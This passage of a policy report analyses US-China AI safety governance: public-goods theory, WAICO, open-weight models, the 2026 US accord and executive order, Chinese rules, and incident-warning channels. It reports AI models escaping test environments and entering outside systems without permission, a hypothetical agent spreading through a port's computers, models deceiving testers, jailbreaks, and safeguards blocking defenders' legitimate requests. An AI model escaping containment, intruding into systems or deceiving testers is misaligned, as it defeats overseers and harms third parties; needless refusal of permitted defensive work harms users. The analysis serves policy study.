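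Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that calling even this part a public good has drawbacks. Companies might invest less in safety research if they expect to have to give away the results. Describing safety as everyone's responsibility may also weaken the moral pressure on the few companies and states that build frontier AI. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with domestic regulation. American nuclear regulation tightened after the accident at Three Mile Island and later contributed to international standards, and aviation safety developed in a similar way.

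The other worry is fairness to poorer countries. They did not create the risks of frontier AI, and strict safety requirements could slow their access to technology they hope will help them develop. They raised the same complaint in climate negotiations, which produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Even if an agreement between Washington and Beijing supplied a global public good, other countries could see it as two rich powers setting terms for everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues raise these points as questions for research.

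Private and club benefits can also help to pay for public ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international research project to which countries would contribute jointly, because AI safety is a public good and may be underfunded by default. The project would publish its safety findings worldwide. Members would collectively own any commercially valuable inventions or could license them cheaply, which would give countries what Olson called a selective incentive to join.

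A club that kept its safety techniques to itself would leave its rival's laboratories more dangerous, and if the greatest danger comes from the least careful developer, the club would be exposed to the result. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough for American officials to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Much alignment research would be harder to share this way, because the same knowledge could help the recipient build more capable models.

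## What Washington and Beijing are able and willing to supply

Kindleberger argued that in 1929 Britain was unable to lead and the United States was unwilling. The most obvious parallel in AI is to see the United States as the leader running out of means and China as the rising power reluctant to contribute. In finance, the economist David Lubin thinks these roles are now reversed. UDLAP's *The 'reverse Kindleberger Trap'* summarises the September 2026 essay in which he argues this, written for Chatham House, a research institute in London. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the Federal Reserve supplied dollars to markets abroad and helped prevent a worse crisis. The United States could do so again, but it may not want to, or may help only its political friends. China would like a larger role but can't take over, because the renminbi still has a limited place in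 the world's monetary system.

Lubin's reversed trap, like Kindleberger's original, leaves the world without a rescuer, but the remedy is different. China may acquire the means to help as it grows, whereas the United States has to become willing, either on its own or because someone gives it a reason.

### What the United States can do

The American lead is widest in computing power. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to a figure from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Investment looks more even. Chatham House gives an expected $98 billion for China in 2025 and $110 billion for the United States, but the American figure covers only private money, so the real gap is probably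 larger.

The two countries' best models are much closer in performance. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (姚, 江 and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. American companies still held the top two places in November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

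Scores for public models probably understate the lead, because American companies have held some systems back. 姚 and colleagues describe one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the world's software and infrastructure during its first month of closed testing. The first companies to have such models are also the first to learn what they can do, so a handful of American companies have information about the newest dangers that nobody else can supply.

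The American government can get some of this information through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Tanner and colleagues point out that a June executive order on early access to frontier models gave the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies, and an advisory role to the centre's parent institute. According to Chatham House, regulators in general have too little computing power and too few technical staff to evaluate frontier models by themselves, so they rely on what developers report or volunteer.

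Much of America's apparent ability to supply AI safety belongs to private companies. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could act with its own dollars, but a president who wanted to supply AI safety to the world would first have to persuade or compel several firms.

### What the administration refuses, and why

Donald Trump showed no sign of wanting the United States to help supply international AI governance. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the United States would keep watch through the Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Two days later, before a summit with Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted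 that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York that same week. According to the article, China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, and Bessent had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the public posture and the private diplomacy don't fully line up. They may be more consistent than that, since Trump refused to let a global body control AI, while Bessent offered a limited exchange to one government that had something to give in return.

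Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that Trump's officials think the AI race has a winner, whereas Joe Biden's thought the United States could lead in AI without necessarily winning. If Trump's officials are right, anything that slows American developers makes the country more likely to lose, even if it makes AI somewhat safer. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wants as much of the world's AI use as possible to run on American models and hardware. Werbach adds that officials expect this widespread use to preserve their leverage over more powerful AI later. Werbach also found that they had narrowed the government's safety work to cybersecurity and alignment, where they accept that catastrophic harm is possible.

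Distrust of global bodies is another reason. Trump told the General Assembly that the people now warning about AI were the same people who had warned about global warming. This is a poor argument because a mistake about one danger would be weak evidence of a mistake about another, and it also misrepresents the climate warnings. Chatham House, which is critical of American policy, gives better grounds for distrust. It observes that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, generally cannot override governments on technology, and decides by consensus, which tends to weaken agreements to what the least willing members will accept. The United States would also bear most of the burden of any global limit on frontier AI, because most of the companies affected are American.

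The preference for bilateral deals also has some merit. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover nearly all frontier AI developers, and a reciprocal exchange between rivals is likely to last longer than one-sided leadership.

But these reasons are much stronger grounds for refusing binding rules than for withholding information. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked on the same day that the countries leading in AI share what they know about emerging safety risks. Sharing this knowledge need not slow anyone down, although some findings would be too dangerous to publish. When the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the White House sent a senior adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

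Chatham House goes further and argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement because it can regulate at home if it chooses. This seems too strong. Domestic regulation does nothing about a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory, and a reciprocal agreement is one of the few ways to get Chinese restraint in return for American. The same objection applies to relying on the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can punish only people within American reach, usually after the harm, and any protection for other countries is incidental.

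Some of the largest companies want more AI governance than their government does, so the refusal is not simply a favour to industry. The day after Trump's speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to begin with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and to build verification and a global alert system from there. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg notes that the testing and verification requirements they propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

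Washington is willing to organise a different kind of cooperation. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by June 2026. Thirty-four other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million, starting with a system to speed shipments of chips and critical minerals through Panama's ports. This cooperation is a club good because the United States can exclude China from it, and it directly benefits American industry.

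### China's plan and China's means

China's declared position is almost the reverse. In July 2025, a few days after the White House published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race", Beijing released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. It proposed building global governance through the UN, helping developing countries to design and govern AI, coordinating regulation, and creating an international framework for AI safety. Emmie Hine, who compares the two plans in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, found the Chinese one less specific. Xi kept to the same theme at the White House in September 2026, saying that the two countries had both the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had claimed that morning that China, like him, wanted to leave things as they were.

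China has fewer means than the United States but more than any other country. It has 15 percent of the largest supercomputers' power, more than all the remaining countries combined. It also has people working on frontier risk. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. They expected the association to face substantial obstacles at home and tension abroad. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing frontier risks and results from their own evaluations. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing models.

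The companies had done less. When the AI Frontiers article appeared in 2025, none of the Chinese developers that had signed the voluntary safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

Chatham House judges that China cannot accept any agreement that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training processes. Without some way to check, an American government would have to take Chinese promises on trust. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so China has less to hide than this judgment suggests, but published weights do not show how a company trained a model or what it is developing next.

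### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The main institution to come out of China's diplomacy is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them. Serbia and Belarus also signed, but no major Western democracy did. According to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries followed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Not all the members have taken a side; Kazakhstan, for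 example, had joined Pax Silica in June.

China had just become the first country to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation when a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), spoke of pushing ahead to get the organisation running.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's budget is unclear. Veronika Blablová wrote in August that little was known about its funding or how it would work, in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS. The firmest promises are in kind. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (about a thousand a year for the whole developing world), centres for cooperation with other regions, and an AI weather-warning system.

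According to the state broadcaster's report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (央视新闻, 2026), the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is a platform for exchange and cooperation whose members remain free to work with anyone else and will face no unnecessary constraints on their own AI development. An organisation that recruits members on those terms will find it hard to restrain a reckless developer later.

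The same account lists three priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries; matching countries' needs with technology and industrial partners, including through open-source projects; and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. None of them mentions frontier risk. However, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body with six member states in WAICO, includes the promotion of safe and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives and common technical standards among its functions. Work on standards could lead to work on safety, and Blablová suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese models, but there is no programme for this yet.

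China can fairly say that it supplies what most governments ask for. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN dialogue in July, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries without advanced chips or trained engineers already lack access, which is a more immediate problem for them than the loss of control over frontier models that others forecast.

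Access and safety are different goods, but official Chinese statements tend to conflate them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as a step towards making AI itself an international public good. A training place is not a public good in the economist's sense, because only one person can use it and the host chooses whom to admit. Training engineers in Ethiopia would be valuable, but it would not reduce the danger from a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

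Western observers disagree about what WAICO is for. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, writing in the same collection as Blablová, sees a parallel institution that could make state control of information look normal, and he warns Europe against dismissing it. Blablová thinks it mostly combines projects that China already runs with individual countries. Her reading is the safer one on the evidence up to November 2026, since the organisation had hardly begun to act. WAICO does not yet have a record like that of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Nye counted in China's favour.

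### Open models as a contribution and a danger

China's most substantial contribution may be the open-weight models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other companies release without any treaty. Anyone can download these models, run them on their own machines and alter them. One user's copy takes nothing from another's, and the developer can't recall it. The models therefore fit the definition of a global public good better than anything else either country offers, although users still need computers and skilled staff.

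姚 and colleagues make the Chinese case that open models turn a resource held by a few countries and companies into a tool that many can use and adapt. In Malaysia, for example, one company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and a DeepSeek model, and a national platform adapts models from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

There is also a safety argument for open models. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, which hosts open models and was hacked by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. He told the Security Council that when his team asked closed American models for help defending against the attack, the safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, and this was a single incident, but it shows that safeguards designed to stop attackers can also stop defenders, who may then need a model that no distant company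 controls.

The case against starts from the same properties. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw them if it later finds a dangerous ability, and people who can alter the model can remove its safeguards. Blablová cites studies in which jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, worked more easily on some leading Chinese models than on comparable Western ones. 姚 and colleagues themselves warn that AI tools without adequate protection could guide non-experts through making biological agents.

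Whether open weights help or harm probably depends on how capable the model is. A free model that translates, tutors and writes ordinary software mostly does good. But releasing one with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would give that ability to every criminal group and every defender at once, and 姚 and colleagues write that Mythos already finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Nobody knows at what level of capability between these two an open model stops being a public good and becomes a public harm that nobody can be shielded from.

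The best open models come out after the best closed ones, which leaves some time to find out what dangerous abilities open models might soon have. The people testing the strongest closed models, most of whom work in the United States, are best placed to use that time. If they published their findings, Chinese developers could make better decisions about what to release. American testing would then help make Chinese openness safer, which gives the two countries something to trade. Werbach describes the two governments as converging on support for open weights, even though American companies mostly keep their best models closed.

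Commercial motives make the Chinese contribution less dependable, but they don't disqualify it, any more than self-interest disqualified Hamada's landlord from building roads. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that China aims to make open models the global default and so erode the pricing power of its American rivals. But nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can download. She doubts that companies with so little profit will have the financial strength to stay in the race, and such a company might stop publishing its best work.

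### How far the reversed trap fits AI

Lubin's description of the established power fits AI fairly well. The United States has the computing power, the strongest models and the earliest knowledge of what they can do, and it shares the benefits selectively, much as he expects it to with dollars. The main difference is that the government has to work through companies, some of which are more willing to share than it is.

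His picture of the rising power does not apply to AI. China can't quickly give the renminbi the dollar's role, but the contributions to AI safety that only China can make do not require the world's largest computers. Beijing can make its developers test models before release, send and answer warnings, and let its scientists publish what they find. China is unable to lead only if leading means replacing the United States as the main source of computing power and frontier research.

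The goods that need both countries, then, are undersupplied mostly because both lack the will to provide them. More chips would let China do more for other countries, but would not make Beijing more willing to admit inspectors or Washington to accept global rules. The placements in the table are judgements based on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Able | United States: voluntary testing of its own companies' models; a warning line with China. China: open-weight models; training for developing countries; a warning line with the United States | United States: global rules that bind its developers. China: outside inspection of confidential models and training |
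| Not yet able | China: computing power for other countries on an American scale | United States: compulsory testing by a public body that can evaluate frontier models without the developers' help |

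## Safety rules for frontier models

The United States and China already have rules for AI, and developers in both countries have signed safety pledges. How well these measures protect other countries depends on what the rules require and whether gaps between the American and Chinese rules could leave a dangerous model unregulated.

### What a rule needs to work across borders

A safety rule shared by two countries must define which models it covers and require a test or a safeguard. It must also set a threshold, meaning a result that obliges the developer to act, for instance by delaying a release. Finally, somebody must be able to check that developers comply.

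Suppose the United States and China agreed on a rule about biological weapons. It might cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and require developers to test how much the model helps a non-expert make a dangerous pathogen. If people using the model did much better than people using only a search engine, the developer could not publish the weights. Each part of this rule could fail separately. A computing limit is easy to state, but developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, so dangerous models would eventually fall below it. If the two countries ran different tests, each would learn little from a pass in the other. If the rule didn't specify which test results bar release, a developer could find the danger, record it and release the model anyway.

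A gap in one country's rules weakens the other's in two ways. First, work moves to where the rules are lax. In the earlier two-country example, strict rules in one country cut the combined chance of a catastrophe from 19 percent to about 11 percent. If enough work then moves abroad to raise the risk from the other country's developers from 10 to 15 percent, the combined chance rises to about 16 percent, and much of the benefit is lost. The strict rules would lose all their benefit only if the foreign risk reached about 18 percent.

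Frontier developers can't easily move their laboratories abroad, because they need enormous data centres and the United States has most of the computing power. Customers and investors can move much faster, so a company that holds a model back for three months of testing may lose them to a foreign competitor that doesn't. This loss is probably a more important problem than laboratories relocating.

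The second way is that the model itself can cross the border. If a developer in the lax country publishes a model's weights, people in the strict country can download them within hours. The strict country's rule still governs what its own developers release, but it does little to limit what criminals there can use. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a Chinese-led report with a co-leader from Cambridge University, concludes that national measures struggle to constrain AI while "no nation can remain unaffected". It therefore argues for a system centred on the UN, which Beijing also prefers. National measures have this weakness whether or not the UN is the right place to fix it.

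### Rules that American developers may decline

Washington has two main sets of rules for frontier models, and a developer can legally decline both.

The older set comes from the executive order of June 2026. According to the consultancy EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies raised concerns about its effect on innovation. The version Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly concerns hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not allow this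 process to become a compulsory licence or permit, and it gives the government no power to stop a release, even if testers find something alarming.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some portions might need to stay confidential but asked him to publish its standards, requirements and structure. They worried that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories.

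There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because publishing the tasks would show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to look safe on them. That doesn't justify hiding the general structure, though. The letter also does not mention that a Chinese regulator cannot align its rules with an American threshold it isn't allowed to see.

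The review may also leave out open-weight models, according to *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column on the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch. If so, it would miss the releases that a developer can never take back. An American review of American models would not have covered DeepSeek or Alibaba anyway, but exempting open models at home would make it harder to ask Beijing to test them before release.

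The second set of rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. (The administration has used "super intelligence" for all AI since that month, so the name does not imply AI that surpasses humans.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft is not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

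- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

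The clause about technical systems was clearly a response to incidents during AI testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. They seem to disagree about how much they have done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

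The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker commitment to a board committee meeting on compliance, which they "aim to" hold by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

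No company has to finish an audit by any particular date. A bigger weakness is that the standards due in January are internal, so six companies could all meet the deadline with six different standards. An auditor could then confirm that a company follows its own rules without anyone having decided whether those rules are strict enough. The signatories did promise to meet regularly and develop standards together, which could lead to a common American standard. That standard would be much more useful to other countries than the accord.

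### Rules that Chinese developers must follow

China's binding rules came earlier and apply mainly to services. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Separate measures have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

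China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the requirements for this assessment in a 2024 technical document. Companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 must be acceptable. A second bank must hold at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. The authorities can keep a service off the market if it misses these thresholds.

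Most of the 31 risks, however, concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model could pass every test question and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do not cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally, although the recent American incidents began with internal use.

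China addresses frontier risk in a different document, the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The revised version treats loss of human control as a risk, and both versions cover the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it doesn't break a law, but Chinese guidance often turns into standards and then into requirements. The rules on generative AI went through a similar sequence, so the framework may be a better guide to China's future rules than to its present ones.

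In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious dangers before release, and be open about what the models can and can't do. The commitments resemble the American accord, which came almost two years later. The companies' poor record on the Seoul commitments is a reason not to rely on these promises.

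### Where the rules overlap

The table compares the two national systems, leaving out American state law. "Voluntary" means that a developer faces no legal penalty for refusing.

| Part of a shared rule | United States | China | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models above a classified cyber threshold; frontier models of six companies | Public AI services in China that could influence opinion | Large chatbots, in practice |
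| Test or safeguard | Voluntary government access before release; voluntary controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Compulsory security assessment and labels; voluntary testing for frontier risks | Testing before release; similar lists of severe dangers |
| Threshold for action | None that stops a release | Pass rates for answers; none for frontier risks | None |
| Check on compliance | Company teams, outside auditors and boards | Government regulators for services; companies themselves for frontier risks | Internal safety teams |

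China requires models to pass tests with numerical thresholds, but these mostly cover harms that stay within its borders. The United States pays more attention to dangers that cross borders, but its tests are voluntary and its thresholds are either secret or left to each company. In principle, either government could fill its gap by borrowing from the other. Beijing could add hacking and biological weapons to an assessment that its companies already have to pass, which would probably take less political effort than creating compulsory tests in Washington.

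Neither government has shown much interest in a new international regulator for this purpose. In September 2026 all G20 members, including China, endorsed a non-binding American framework that favours sector-specific rules, advises against new regulatory agencies and encourages governments to evaluate technology with industry. Common tests would be consistent with the framework if existing bodies ran them.

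### What the two presidents have agreed

The clearest rule the two countries share is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to this at a meeting in November 2024, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

The promise was easy to make, since there is no sign that either leader wanted to give the decision to a machine. It was also narrow, because it would still be kept if an AI system scanned satellite data, concluded that missiles were on their way and recommended a response to a president who had only minutes to decide. Qi Haotian of Peking University argues in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's security centre, that AI enters the process at many points rather than simply replacing the person who orders a launch.

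Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in the same collection, still regards the agreement as an important red line. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and he sees possible benefits in some uses. He suggests dividing nuclear systems and possible conflicts into stages and looking for the risky points in each, while inviting Britain, France, Russia and others to adopt the principle. But he thinks secrecy around nuclear weapons makes checking extremely hard, so he would start by spreading and deepening the principle instead of attempting technical cooperation between the two militaries. The agreement specifies which decision it covers and what safeguard it requires, but neither side has a way to check the other's compliance.

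Expectations were higher before the Shenzhen talks of November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help with the second part of a shared rule. Washington's secrecy would be an obstacle, though, because officials who won't show the NSA's benchmark to the American public are very unlikely to show it to Beijing. The two sides could more easily exchange methods for designing tests, or discuss dangers other than hacking.

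The accounts of what the leaders then agreed do not match:

- Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- The Chinese account, also cited by Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that this commitment appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

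Trump's remark is a change from September, when he said that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail, but he didn't identify any rules. Beijing has used the Chinese phrase for years. Bessent's version is by far the most ambitious. The 2024 agreement covered one decision that almost never arises, whereas armed forces make military decisions constantly and increasingly with AI.

It might even go beyond published American policy. As Qi describes it, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. That can allow a person to approve a mission in advance and let the weapon select its targets. Nobody has published the wording that would settle whether this counts as a human being "always involved". Bessent may have been summarising loosely, or the two sides may have agreed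 verbally but failed to settle on a text. Either way, military planners in Washington and Beijing have no new instruction to follow, and the 2024 statement remains the firmer commitment.

### Whether Europe and California can fill in

The two governments might not need to agree on safety rules if other jurisdictions already bound the same companies. The European Union and California both have laws for frontier developers.

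The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the act's original timetable let the European Commission impose them from August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not the California law. The California act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents, with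 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

These laws do bind most of the American companies that signed the accord. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters in California and large businesses in Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but it still has to obey the act. Some of what these companies voluntarily promised Trump is close to what these laws already require, so the accord is easier to keep but achieves less.

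The laws constrain Chinese developers much less. The AI Act covers a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe, and its exemption for open-source models does not extend to those with systemic risk. But a company with few European customers can leave the market, and a regulator that wins a case against it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. California can do even less about a developer with no business in the state. European law also applies to models that companies put on the market, so it has limited reach over the strongest systems while developers keep them in-house. California's law is better here because it requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use, but Congress could override it.

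Outside rules therefore make American developers somewhat safer but do not close the main gap between the two countries. They may also strengthen the feeling in Washington that any new restraint falls mostly on American companies.

### Rules, common rules or verification

American and Chinese developers already face several sets of safety rules, and the lists of severe dangers are similar. Which rules the two countries still lack depends on how much a rule would burden the developers who follow it.

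Some rules would benefit each country even if the other cheated. China, like the United States, does not want terrorists to get help with a pathogen, and a Chinese model that provided such help would put China's own population at risk. Requiring developers to test for this before publishing weights is close to the assurance game described earlier, but the two countries lack a common test and threshold. Each government could begin by publishing what it tests for and what result would stop a release, while keeping the dangerous details secret. This would not require inspecting the other's laboratories.

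The United States can already check compliance with part of such a rule. Anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can test it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with several DeepSeek models in 2025. Beijing cannot do the same with the best American models, because their developers keep the weights private and do not offer their services in China. Under a reciprocal arrangement, Chinese testers would need some supervised access to these models, or Beijing would have to trust audits that American companies commission themselves. Those audits will not reassure Beijing if the auditors report only to company boards.

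Rules that slow a developer down are much harder to establish. A limit on training, or a long pause after a worrying test, could make a company lose its lead, so each government would want proof that the other's companies had stopped too. Testing published weights would not provide that proof. The main obstacle is verification, and agreeing on a common text first would achieve little because the rivals would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

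## Warning each other of AI incidents

Warning a rival about an accident is easier for a government than slowing its own developers down. Neither side has to admit inspectors or agree on a common test, and the sender may also benefit if the rival could otherwise mistake the accident for an attack. This is probably why an incident channel is the most concrete thing the United States and China have agreed on for frontier AI. However, their published texts contain only one sentence each about it, and a useful warning requires much more than a communication channel between the two governments.

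### What has to happen before a warning helps

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and spreads through the computers of a Chinese port. This scenario resembles testing incidents that American developers have already reported. People in both countries would have to complete seven steps before a warning from Washington could help the port.

1. The company notices. Its engineers may not be watching that test closely, and the agent may leave few traces. The port may well notice first, and all it can see is an intrusion from American servers.
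2. The company tells its government. The federal measures of 2026 are voluntary, and the company's lawyers may worry about lawsuits or the share price. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the report goes to a state office that does not deal with Beijing.
3. Officials work out how serious the incident is. They need a threshold, and staff who can tell a model acting by itself from a hacker who used one. If an intelligence agency makes the case secret, the people who run the channel may never hear of it.
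4. Somebody decides to tell China. A useful warning would reveal what the model can do and how the company lost control of it. Officials who hope to fix the problem quietly within a day have a strong reason to wait.
5. The message arrives. Someone in Beijing has to answer, understand it and know whom to wake.
6. Chinese experts check it. They may suspect that Washington is covering for a deliberate attack, or wants to trick them into shutting down a port.
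7. The port acts. It needs to know which machines to disconnect and what traces to look for, so a bare statement that something has gone wrong is of little use. It may also need the company to switch off servers in the United States, in which case the two sides have to keep talking.

China has stricter reporting rules than the United States. Since 2021, makers of network products in China have had two days to report a newly found flaw to the industry ministry, and since November 2025 network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents within hours. But the 2021 rules forbid companies and researchers from disclosing an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a flaw in widely used software, the laboratory could tell the software's maker, but a warning to the US government would have to come from the Chinese government.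 Neither set of rules obviously covers a model that deceives its testers without accessing an outside network.

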